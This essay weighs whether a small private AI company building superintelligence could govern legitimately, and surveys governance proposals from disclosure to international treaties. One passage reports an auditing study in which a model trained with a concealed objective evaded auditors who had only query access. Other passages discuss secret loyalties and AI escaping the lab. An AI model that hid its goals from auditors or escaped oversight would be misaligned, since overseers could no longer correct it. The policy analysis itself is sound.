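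Hardly any government has the actual consent of everyone it rules, so many philosophers base legitimacy on fair procedure instead. On democratic accounts, a law can bind people who voted against it because they had an equal say in making it. A private group can't meet this condition by itself, although it could submit to a body that does. In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, the philosopher David Enoch describes a view that a state may enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". If that is right, a company that used its AI to impose an excellent law on a country would still lack legitimacy, because of how the law was made.

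A fair vote may not be enough either. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, and asks about the legitimacy of an elected government that fails to protect its people from climate change. Her argument makes legitimacy harder for a democracy to achieve, but it doesn't imply that someone with better policies may rule without a vote.

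A third account, which owes most to John Rawls, requires rulers to act on basic principles that all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept. An AI that refused to help anyone build a biological weapon would easily meet this standard. Sutskever's proposal for an AI that cares about all sentient life might not, because reasonable people disagree about whether AIs can feel anything and how much it would matter if they did.

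Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies power and AI, argues that new forms of power need proper procedures and the right people in charge. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell that they are being governed this way, which they can do only if the powerful can explain their decisions. Lazar therefore considers giving at least some explanations a democratic duty.

His argument is about power in general, so applying it to SSI is an inference. If it does apply, a company that governed wisely in secret would still wrong the people it governed, because they couldn't tell whether it was wise or just lucky. The company would have to explain both the AI's calculations and why it gave the AI its instructions.

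The results-based account is the most favourable to a private group. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. For example, swimmers are usually safer obeying a lifeguard's flags than judging the water themselves. A superintelligence could pass this test on many subjects. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well, and self-government may be one of them. Applying the test also requires evidence of good judgement, and SSI has no record that outsiders can examine.

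### The case for rule by the competent

The political scientist Robert Dahl worried for decades about whether democracies could control nuclear weapons. In a 1953 essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) excerpts, he wrote that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he compared democracy with "guardianship", rule by an elite with superior knowledge and virtue. His guardians would know the public good, know how to achieve it, and have the will to pursue it.

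Dahl wrote about nuclear weapons, but the case for guardians is at least as strong for superintelligence. Few voters could judge whether a safety test is sound. A wrong decision might kill everyone, including children and future generations, who have no vote. And if careful developers wait for the public to decide while reckless ones carry on, the reckless ones decide for everybody. Suppose experts would correctly judge whether a launch is safe 90% of the time and voters 60%. Letting voters decide would then quadruple the chance of a mistake, from 10% to 40%.

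Dahl's answer was that such decisions are never purely technical. Experts may know more about how likely a disaster is, but they have no special knowledge of which risks other people should accept, or for what purpose. Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose all experts agree that launching a superintelligence today has a 5% chance of killing everyone, that ten more years of work would cut this to 1%, and that a successful launch would end most disease. On average, waiting would save:

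(0.05 − 0.01) × 8 billion = 320 million lives

But about 60 million people die each year, so roughly 600 million would die during the wait, and an immediate launch might save more than 320 million of them. Someone who counts only people alive now might therefore launch at once, while someone who cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent would probably wait. A dying patient and a healthy twenty-year-old would also have different interests. The experts in this example agree on every fact, but they can't determine from their expertise whose preference should win.

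Guardians may also know little about the people they decide for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expected AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and agreed that people should be angry at its developers. He wasn't worried about facing that anger, because "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." One employee's remark doesn't represent a company, but it illustrates why people have usually wanted a vote rather than a promise that capable people will look after them.

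Dahl's other objection was that nobody can correct guardians who turn out to be mistaken or corrupt. If the public could remove them, they would no longer be guardians in his sense. SSI's leaders would have a further difficulty, because they got their positions through research and fundraising, and nobody selected them for moral knowledge.

Democracies have nevertheless left nuclear weapons largely to a few people, which a defender of guardianship could call a precedent. Sterre van Buuren concludes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that no theory of nuclear strategy makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* treats the arrangement as a warning, and quotes an argument, based on Dahl, that leaving such decisions to leaders is "at odds with the principle of equality". Even as a precedent, it wouldn't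 help SSI much, because the American president, who can order a nuclear strike alone, is elected.

The strongest argument for guardians is the danger from reckless rivals, which Dahl's reply doesn't remove. If a disaster were days away and only one company could stop it, most people would probably want the company to act. The emergency would justify that specific action, much as a fire justifies breaking a neighbour's window to put it out, but it wouldn't give the company a right to keep deciding for everyone afterwards. A private group that could declare its own emergency and decide when it ended would have something much closer to a general power to rule.

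### Do inventors need permission?

Ordinary companies don't need a public mandate to invent things, even when their inventions change millions of lives. Nobody held a vote on the shipping container, which eliminated many dockworkers' jobs and made trade far cheaper. If inventors needed majority approval, people would miss out on many things they would have come to value, and researchers would lose much of their freedom.

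The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections:

- The call for participation doesn't respond to a real need to legitimise anything.
- Existing forms of governance already do much of the work.
- Participation takes a lot of resources, which can itself cause injustice.
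- The participants may overlook moral problems or create new ones.
- More participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call.

The practical objections are reasonable. A citizen who had to help decide every change to every AI system would have no time for anything else, and people with spare time and money would dominate the meetings. Himmelreich would rather make the government bodies that already carry out public decisions more democratic, but he doesn't conclude that companies should govern themselves.

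*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight initially plausible arguments against democratising AI are mistaken. It also notes that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises four meanings identified by Elizabeth Seger, an AI governance researcher: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading its benefits, and giving more people influence over decisions about it. A company could do the first three generously and still make every important decision itself. If SSI gave everyone free access to a superintelligence, that would democratise the system's use but not its governance.

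Himmelreich's first objection is the most important for SSI. If a company only makes things that others are free to refuse, it doesn't rule anyone, so it has no rule to legitimise. For SSI, the objection holds only if this would still be true of a company with a superintelligence.

### When does invention become rule?

As far as outsiders know, SSI only does research, and fifty people running experiments on their own computers don't make decisions for anyone else, however ambitious their goal.

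The position changes when the research puts other people at risk. People routinely impose small risks on each other without asking permission, for example by driving. They accept this partly because most of them benefit from traffic, public authorities set the speed limits, and insurers pay for accidents. None of these reasons would apply to an experiment with a one in a thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people, or 8 million deaths on average. No insurer could pay, and the people who chose the level of risk would be the ones who hoped to profit from it. A company can create such a risk before it releases anything, if an AI in its laboratory could escape or help build a more dangerous successor.

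The company wouldn't yet be ruling anyone, but it would need some public authority to approve the risk. Similarly, the owners of a nuclear power station need a licence even though they have no wish to govern the town next to it.

A private group that uses a superintelligence starts to rule people when they can no longer refuse what it does. Patients can turn down a cancer drug that a company sells. But if the company used a superintelligence to disable its rivals' computers, or decided which side of a war could defend itself, the people affected would have no such choice. People can also lose the ability to refuse gradually. Farmers might start using an AI because it gives good advice, and after twenty years be unable to grow food without it. The company could then set terms for a whole country without threatening anyone.

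The same company could therefore need no mandate for its early work, but need a licence for a dangerous experiment and the authority of a government to use the result.

### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Superintelligence Statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. They include five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

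Under the second condition, a company that convinced every scientist that its system was safe would still need public support. SSI promises only a safe superintelligence, which would not be enough. But the statement doesn't define buy-in, which could mean a majority in American opinion polls, a vote in Congress or a referendum in every country.

Most of the available polling is American. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey the institute commissioned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers trust in the industry. Teslo's essay describing Lin's interview is mainly about a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

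| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% backed fast, unregulated development |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | Keeping AI under human control as a government priority | About 80% called it extremely or very important |
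| Labow (AP-NORC) | Same | Which party would handle AI better | 23% Democrats, 21% Republicans, 39% neither |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some; 74% not so much or none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | Requiring independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Teslo (Blue Rose) | Just over 2,000 US adults, 2026 | Humans making all major decisions | 68% in favour |
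| Teslo (Blue Rose) | Same | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% against |

The results depend on the options people had. Blue Rose found that 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing. When Quinnipiac offered four choices about the pace of development, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey combines two groups. Transformer reports that 30% never wanted superhuman AI and 34% wanted it only after someone had shown it to be safe and controllable, so proof of safety might satisfy only the second group.

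The general direction of opinion depends much less on wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

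Teslo points out that the Blue Rose questions described futures that AI developers present as success, so many respondents were rejecting AI that works as its makers intend. A developer can't assume that people will approve once they see that the system is safe.

These polls don't give anyone a right to rule or take one away. Respondents answer quickly, often about technology they have never seen, and nearly everyone in the world lives outside the United States. But the polls make it very hard for a developer to claim that the public has tacitly agreed. They also show no obvious replacement for the companies, since a large share of Americans trust neither party with AI.

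### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued openly about the possibility that AI itself might govern. A month earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had started criticising what he called the industry's "silent consensus". In a lecture at Harvard, he said that many people in AI expected machines to take over running companies and governments, a consensus he said he despised. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

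Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument for this resembles Raz's test. Its supporters think that if AI becomes better than any person at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

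Mills linked the view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the matter to old arguments about autocracy, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security justified giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". This is close to Dahl's position on guardians.

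Amodei distinguished between letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and letting it govern, which he called "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Mills reported in a second article that Amodei nevertheless accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

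The distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible, but some important cases fall between the two. In a 2024 essay, Amodei raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. He said the AI's judgements could derive from human values. Still, deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. Whether an AI's decision binds people who can't refuse it matters more than how many steps the AI completes alone.

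In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that Amodei's reply matched his earlier public statements, but doubted that any laboratory had a workable way to keep people in charge. He thought that every plan for avoiding a handover was at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligence. Altman and Brockman answered with *People must remain in control of the future*, their proposal for limits on superintelligence, which OpenAI published on 30 November. The company wants society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but Constantin pointed out that the proposal didn't name anyone to check that laboratories keep to the limits.

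### Who could authorise a handover?

Handing authority to an AI is itself a use of authority, so it needs authorisation too. A tenant can't give away the landlord's house, even to someone who would look after it better. If SSI's leaders put a wise and kind superintelligence in charge of the world, they would be giving away the right to govern it, which they never had. They would also be choosing who governs, which is one of the largest political decisions anyone can make.

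An elected government has a better claim to delegate power than a private group does, but only within limits. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates can take that power back. If it permanently gave power to an AI that nobody could switch off, it would also be deciding for people not yet born, who had no vote in the election that chose it. Their approval in later polls would be weak evidence of consent if the AI could influence what they thought.

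A government might also hand over power gradually, without a decision that anyone could authorise. A minister could accept an AI's advice on one budget, then on every budget, until nobody in the department knew how to write one. Each step might be lawful and useful. By the time voters objected, the government might no longer be able to manage without the system or the company that ran it.

Keeping humans in control avoids rule by AI, but it does not settle which humans. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. If SSI's staff of about fifty alone commanded a superintelligence, the other 8 billion people might have no more say than if the AI were in charge.

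## What arrangements could give outsiders a say?

Disclosure, binding promises, shared ownership and new laws could each give outsiders some say over a superintelligence. But most proposals either inform the public without giving it a vote, or give the decision to a government that may be as hard to restrain as the company. Few would bind a firm of about fifty people that releases nothing, unless lawmakers wrote them to cover such a firm.

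### Disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project ends with proposals for preventing secret AGI development. Chief executives would first declare that training AGI in secret, if it turned out to be possible, would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Companies would then accept reporting duties, either voluntarily or by law, that made the promise hard to break:

- Once its AI reached a set score on agreed tests, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems.
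- At least 10,000 outside researchers could use every model the company still used internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for faults.
- The company would publish a safety case, a document that argues its work isn't endangering the public, and invite comments on it.
- Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking the company first.

A duty triggered by a test score suits SSI better than one triggered by revenue, because it could cover a company that sells nothing and needs little computing power. But someone would have to check that the company ran the tests and reported the results honestly. As a voluntary pledge, it would bind SSI only if SSI signed, and the company has announced nothing like it.

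The 10,000 researchers would outnumber SSI's staff by 200 to one. If each used $500 of computing a month, the bill would be $60 million a year, which SSI could afford. The demand on staff time might be a bigger problem, since a secure service for that many users is close to a product. Kokotajlo concedes that disclosure would also give some bad actors information sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm, because China can't build AI faster by reading a safety case.

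These measures would help outsiders judge whether a system is ready, but Kokotajlo admits that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decision. The kind of access also matters. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. Thousands of researchers who could only question a model might find many ordinary faults and still miss a secret loyalty.

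Kokotajlo had set out a related plan in *Time* magazine in 2024 with Dean Ball, then a policy researcher wary of heavy regulation. They proposed that companies report important new capabilities when they first observe them, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, publish safety cases, and protect whistleblowers. Publishing the rules would show outsiders whose instructions a system is trained to put first, and would barely weaken security. SSI could publish its rules now if it has decided on them.

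A newer proposal from the same organisation, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have a company disclose how much of its computing power goes to customers, to safety work and to making AI more capable, with an independent auditor verifying the figures. The example company in the paper spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would then cap that share, and they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An auditor can inspect machines whether or not their owner has customers, so the disclosure could work at SSI. The cap would be much harsher there, because SSI would have to give the freed chips to safety research, rent them out or leave them idle, whereas a large company could use them to serve customers.

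### Promises about use

Kokotajlo's essay lists requests a secret AGI project might receive. The military wants help winning the next war, the lawyers want to defeat lawsuits, the security team wants to identify leakers, and the publicists want to beat the company's critics. Everyone with access asks for advice, on anything from office politics to national strategy. None of these requests looks like a coup, so the company needs rules for them before they arrive. Such rules are also easier to agree on early, while nobody knows who will have the system.

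**No secret direction.** A company could publish whom its AI obeys and promise that no leader can give the AI hidden orders or loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules of this kind, with audits to check them. Auditors could enforce the promise only if they could inspect the weights and training data and report their findings to someone with power over the company. Inspections would delay each important use of the AI, and each auditor would add to the risk that SSI's methods leak.

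The company could record every instruction anyone gives the system and keep a copy with an outside custodian, so that staff couldn't quietly delete an entry. The custodian could alert a regulator, and a court could order the company to produce the log. Logging slows the work very little, but a complete log would contain the company's research plans, so thieves would want it. Somebody would also have to read the log to discover abuse, and by then it may be too late if the system works fast.

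**Shared control of instructions.** The company could require several people to approve any change to the system's basic rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five keyholders, that any three can approve a change, and that each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse. The chance that at least three would agree is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

That is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single leader. Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance to 0.001%. But if each keyholder also had a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, a group that needed all five would fail to act 41% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a three-of-five group.

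Encryption could enforce the rule for stored weights if the key were split among the keyholders. Once the system is running, though, whoever operates the machines may be able to bypass the keyholders. Five keyholders who were all friends of Sutskever also wouldn't be independent. Outsiders would have a say only if some of the keyholders answered to somebody else, such as a court or a legislature.

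**Sharing the benefits.** *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of their extremely large profits, for example those above 1% of world output, a threshold now above $1 trillion a year. A company that signs gives up nothing unless its profits grow that large. If the commitment is a binding contract, the beneficiaries could sue to enforce it.

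A company that kept its superintelligence to itself might become very powerful without reporting such a profit, so the clause might never take effect at SSI. Giving shares to a public fund now would avoid that problem. Either arrangement would give the public money, but the company would still decide how to use the system.

All of these promises would be voluntary for SSI. Shareholders might be able to enforce a promise in the company's charter, and investors could enforce one in a contract they had signed, but either group could also agree to drop it. A promise protects outsiders more reliably if the company can't change it without the consent of somebody outside.

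### Public and shared ownership

#### A government project

A government could take over SSI, merge it with other laboratories or license a single national project. Elected officials would have some control over all the important decisions, including the system's values. Forethought expects such a project to be better protected against spies, but more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. A national project would bind a small firm only if the government absorbed it or banned private competitors.

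The main danger is that power taken from the founders would go to the president. AGI companies will probably work closely with the American government anyway, but the president's time is limited, so the White House can control each project more closely when there are fewer of them. Forethought's researchers suggest several checks, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The government could also bar the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. But it could drop these rules later.

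#### An international project

Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), suggest copying Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in 1964. Members paid for the satellites, and their votes were based on their investment and use. The American member started with 61% of the vote, but important decisions also needed votes from other members, and permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%.

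The Intelsat precedent shows that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes accept partners and later give up its majority. An AGI project built this way could give its members a vote on access to the system, its values and later changes to it. But Intelsat needed nine years to reach its permanent agreements, and a project with many members is easier to spy on. A superintelligence might also help the United States overrule its partners, which satellites couldn't do.

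SSI could ignore such a project unless its own government joined and outlawed private rivals. Power would then move from a company to a group of governments. The largest member might still dominate the group, and people in countries outside it would have no vote. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network, and China might do the same with AGI.

#### Open Global Investment

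Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more private companies develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. The host government would set rules for responsible conduct and protect shareholders' rights. Bostrom's case is mostly practical. Companies, stock markets and property law already exist, so the arrangement could start quickly. Foreign countries that owned part of the leading company would also have less reason to sabotage it. Ownership would be unequal, but Bostrom compares it with a national project, in which most foreigners would own nothing.

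At SSI's last published valuation of $32 billion, an equal stake in the company for every person on Earth would cost about $4 per person. But people buy shares in proportion to their wealth. The World Inequality Lab estimated in 2022 that the poorest half of humanity owned about 2% of the world's wealth and the richest tenth owned 76%. If shareholdings followed the same pattern, the average person in the richest tenth would have 190 times as many votes as the average person in the poorest half. Investment funds would cast many of those votes on their clients' behalf.

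Founders can also sell shares while keeping voting control, as Anthropic's recent listing showed. Bostrom's model would therefore spread profits more reliably than power. SSI could adopt the model by listing its shares, and would then have to disclose who controls it. It would also have to explain itself to public investors, a kind of pressure its founders wanted to avoid.

### The political proposals of late 2026

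The most recent American agreement is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. SSI's largest known investor is among them, but SSI is not. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

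#### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei asked for a law on 30 November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called it an "early outline" with five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
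- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Evaluators from outside would work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access".
- Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

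The first three would go further than any current American law towards opening up a company like SSI, because they would all apply before a release. They mostly concern whether a system is safe enough to train or use, and would give outsiders much less say over its values or whose orders it follows. Evaluators might notice if a founder began to misuse the system, but Amodei's list of risks to test for consists of biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". A gradual concentration of power would fit only the last of these, if any.

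Embedded evaluators could matter more at SSI than at a large laboratory, because five of them would make up a tenth of SSI's staff and could get to know everyone's work. But each of them could also leak a secret method.

The waiting period has a clearer drawback. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic's wait could get longer. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, a company that stopped completely would miss 1.13-fold growth in 14 days and 2.2-fold growth in 90. In practice it would lose less, because it could keep working with its older models. A company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals, but a law that made every company wait might hardly change their order.

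#### Who would the law cover?

Whether Amodei's outline would bind SSI depends on the definition of a frontier model. Anthropic (2026) proposed one in June that would apply the rules to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test improves on the revenue thresholds in current state laws. If SSI spent Nvidia's reported $5 billion over three years, it would spend about $1.7 billion a year. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations might cost only about $14 million on 2023 chips, so SSI could easily meet the compute threshold too. But the compute test could miss a breakthrough that needed less computing. Anthropic itself recognised that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities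 might make sense later.

The penalties also have a gap. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends fines tied to a developer's worldwide annual revenue, but SSI has no revenue, so its fine would be zero. To deter SSI, the law would need a minimum fine or a penalty based on spending.

| Proposal | What triggers the duties | Would it cover a firm with no product? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's reporting duties | A set score on tests of internal systems | Yes, if they became law |
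| White House accord | A company's signature | Only if it signed |
| Anthropic's June thresholds | Compute, plus either revenue or research spending | Yes, if it spent enough |
| Amodei's November outline | The start of training or internal use of a frontier model | Yes, if its model counted as frontier |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | Only if a government turned it into law |

#### Is it regulatory capture?

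Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. The accusation arose in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) argued that established companies could adapt to such rules at the lowest cost, while newcomers would have to pay a great deal to enter the market. It counted only five companies above Anthropic's June thresholds: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

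The strongest evidence for the accusation is how much the draft protected developers. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the bill didn't mention the harm of allowing it. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the bill might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

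Amodei's November outline is tougher because it includes licensed testers and a government power to block internal use. It would also restrict Anthropic, which makes it seem less like an attempt to capture the market, though a large company can still gain from costly rules if they hurt smaller competitors more. If compliance took ten full-time staff, that would be a fifth of SSI's workforce and a tiny part of Anthropic's. The spending threshold limits this problem, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford ten more people.

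In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a different objection to an earlier essay by Amodei. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the company winning the race should have so much influence over its rules. That is a good reason for Congress to take advice from people with no stake in the result, but embedded evaluators and a power to block internal use could still be good ideas whoever proposed them. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" because a single defector could endanger the public.

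#### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails for the agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

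The second and third would give outsiders information and some power to check when a system is ready. Checks by independent experts would take a company some time and reduce its confidentiality. The announcement doesn't mention SSI, but it doesn't limit them to products, large companies or models above a certain size, so in principle they could cover SSI. However, the announcement contains no penalties, and G20 agreements don't legally bind the members. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and plans to speak to Altman.

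The compact would bind a company in Palo Alto, such as SSI, only if the United States made it law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable as obstacles. A compact among only willing countries could make their own laboratories more open without giving anyone a say over SSI.

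### A firm of fifty calls its government

Suppose a California company with fifty staff and no customers tells the Commerce Department that it has an AI system far more capable than any on sale. It is using the system for research and has no plans to release it.

#### Under present arrangements

A few officials learn of the system, then the White House and probably the intelligence agencies. No AI law requires them to tell Congress, other governments or the public. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that a recent executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government secure access to some powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release to trusted partners. But the company isn't planning a release, so that early access might never begin.

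The government could still act. The Miami Herald reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the next day. A similar order to the company of fifty would cut off its foreign staff and overseas offices, but its American researchers could continue working.

The company has the best chance of objecting to what the government does. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March after the government labelled it a national security threat, and publicly disagreed with the June order. Employees could warn officials about a danger, but the officials already know about the system. If the founder and the president agree on how to use it, nobody else who knows has clear authority to stop them. Members of Congress could hold hearings only if somebody told them about the system.

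#### Under Kokotajlo's disclosure rules

The company would have published its test results as soon as the system passed the agreed score, so journalists, rivals and foreign governments would have learned about it at the same time as Washington. Thousands of researchers could have tested the system and disputed the safety case, and the company's employees could have joined in publicly. Congress could have called the founder to testify while there was still time to pass a law.

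None of these people could order the company to stop. Rivals might also race harder once they knew about the system. The founder and the president could still make a private deal, but they would have to carry it out in public, and many more people could organise against them.

#### Under Amodei's outline

If the company's model counted as frontier, the company would have assessed its risks before training began, and the evaluators in its office would probably have known about its progress for months. Government testers would examine the model before the researchers could rely on it. The government could block its internal use and make the company wait before using it to build a successor.

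The evaluators and testers could object early, and the government could enforce its decision. Amodei also wants a well-defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" when officials block a model. But if the president wanted the system for himself, officials who answer to him might approve its use, and the company would have no reason to appeal. Outsiders could challenge the approval only if the law made the decision public and let a court review it at their request.
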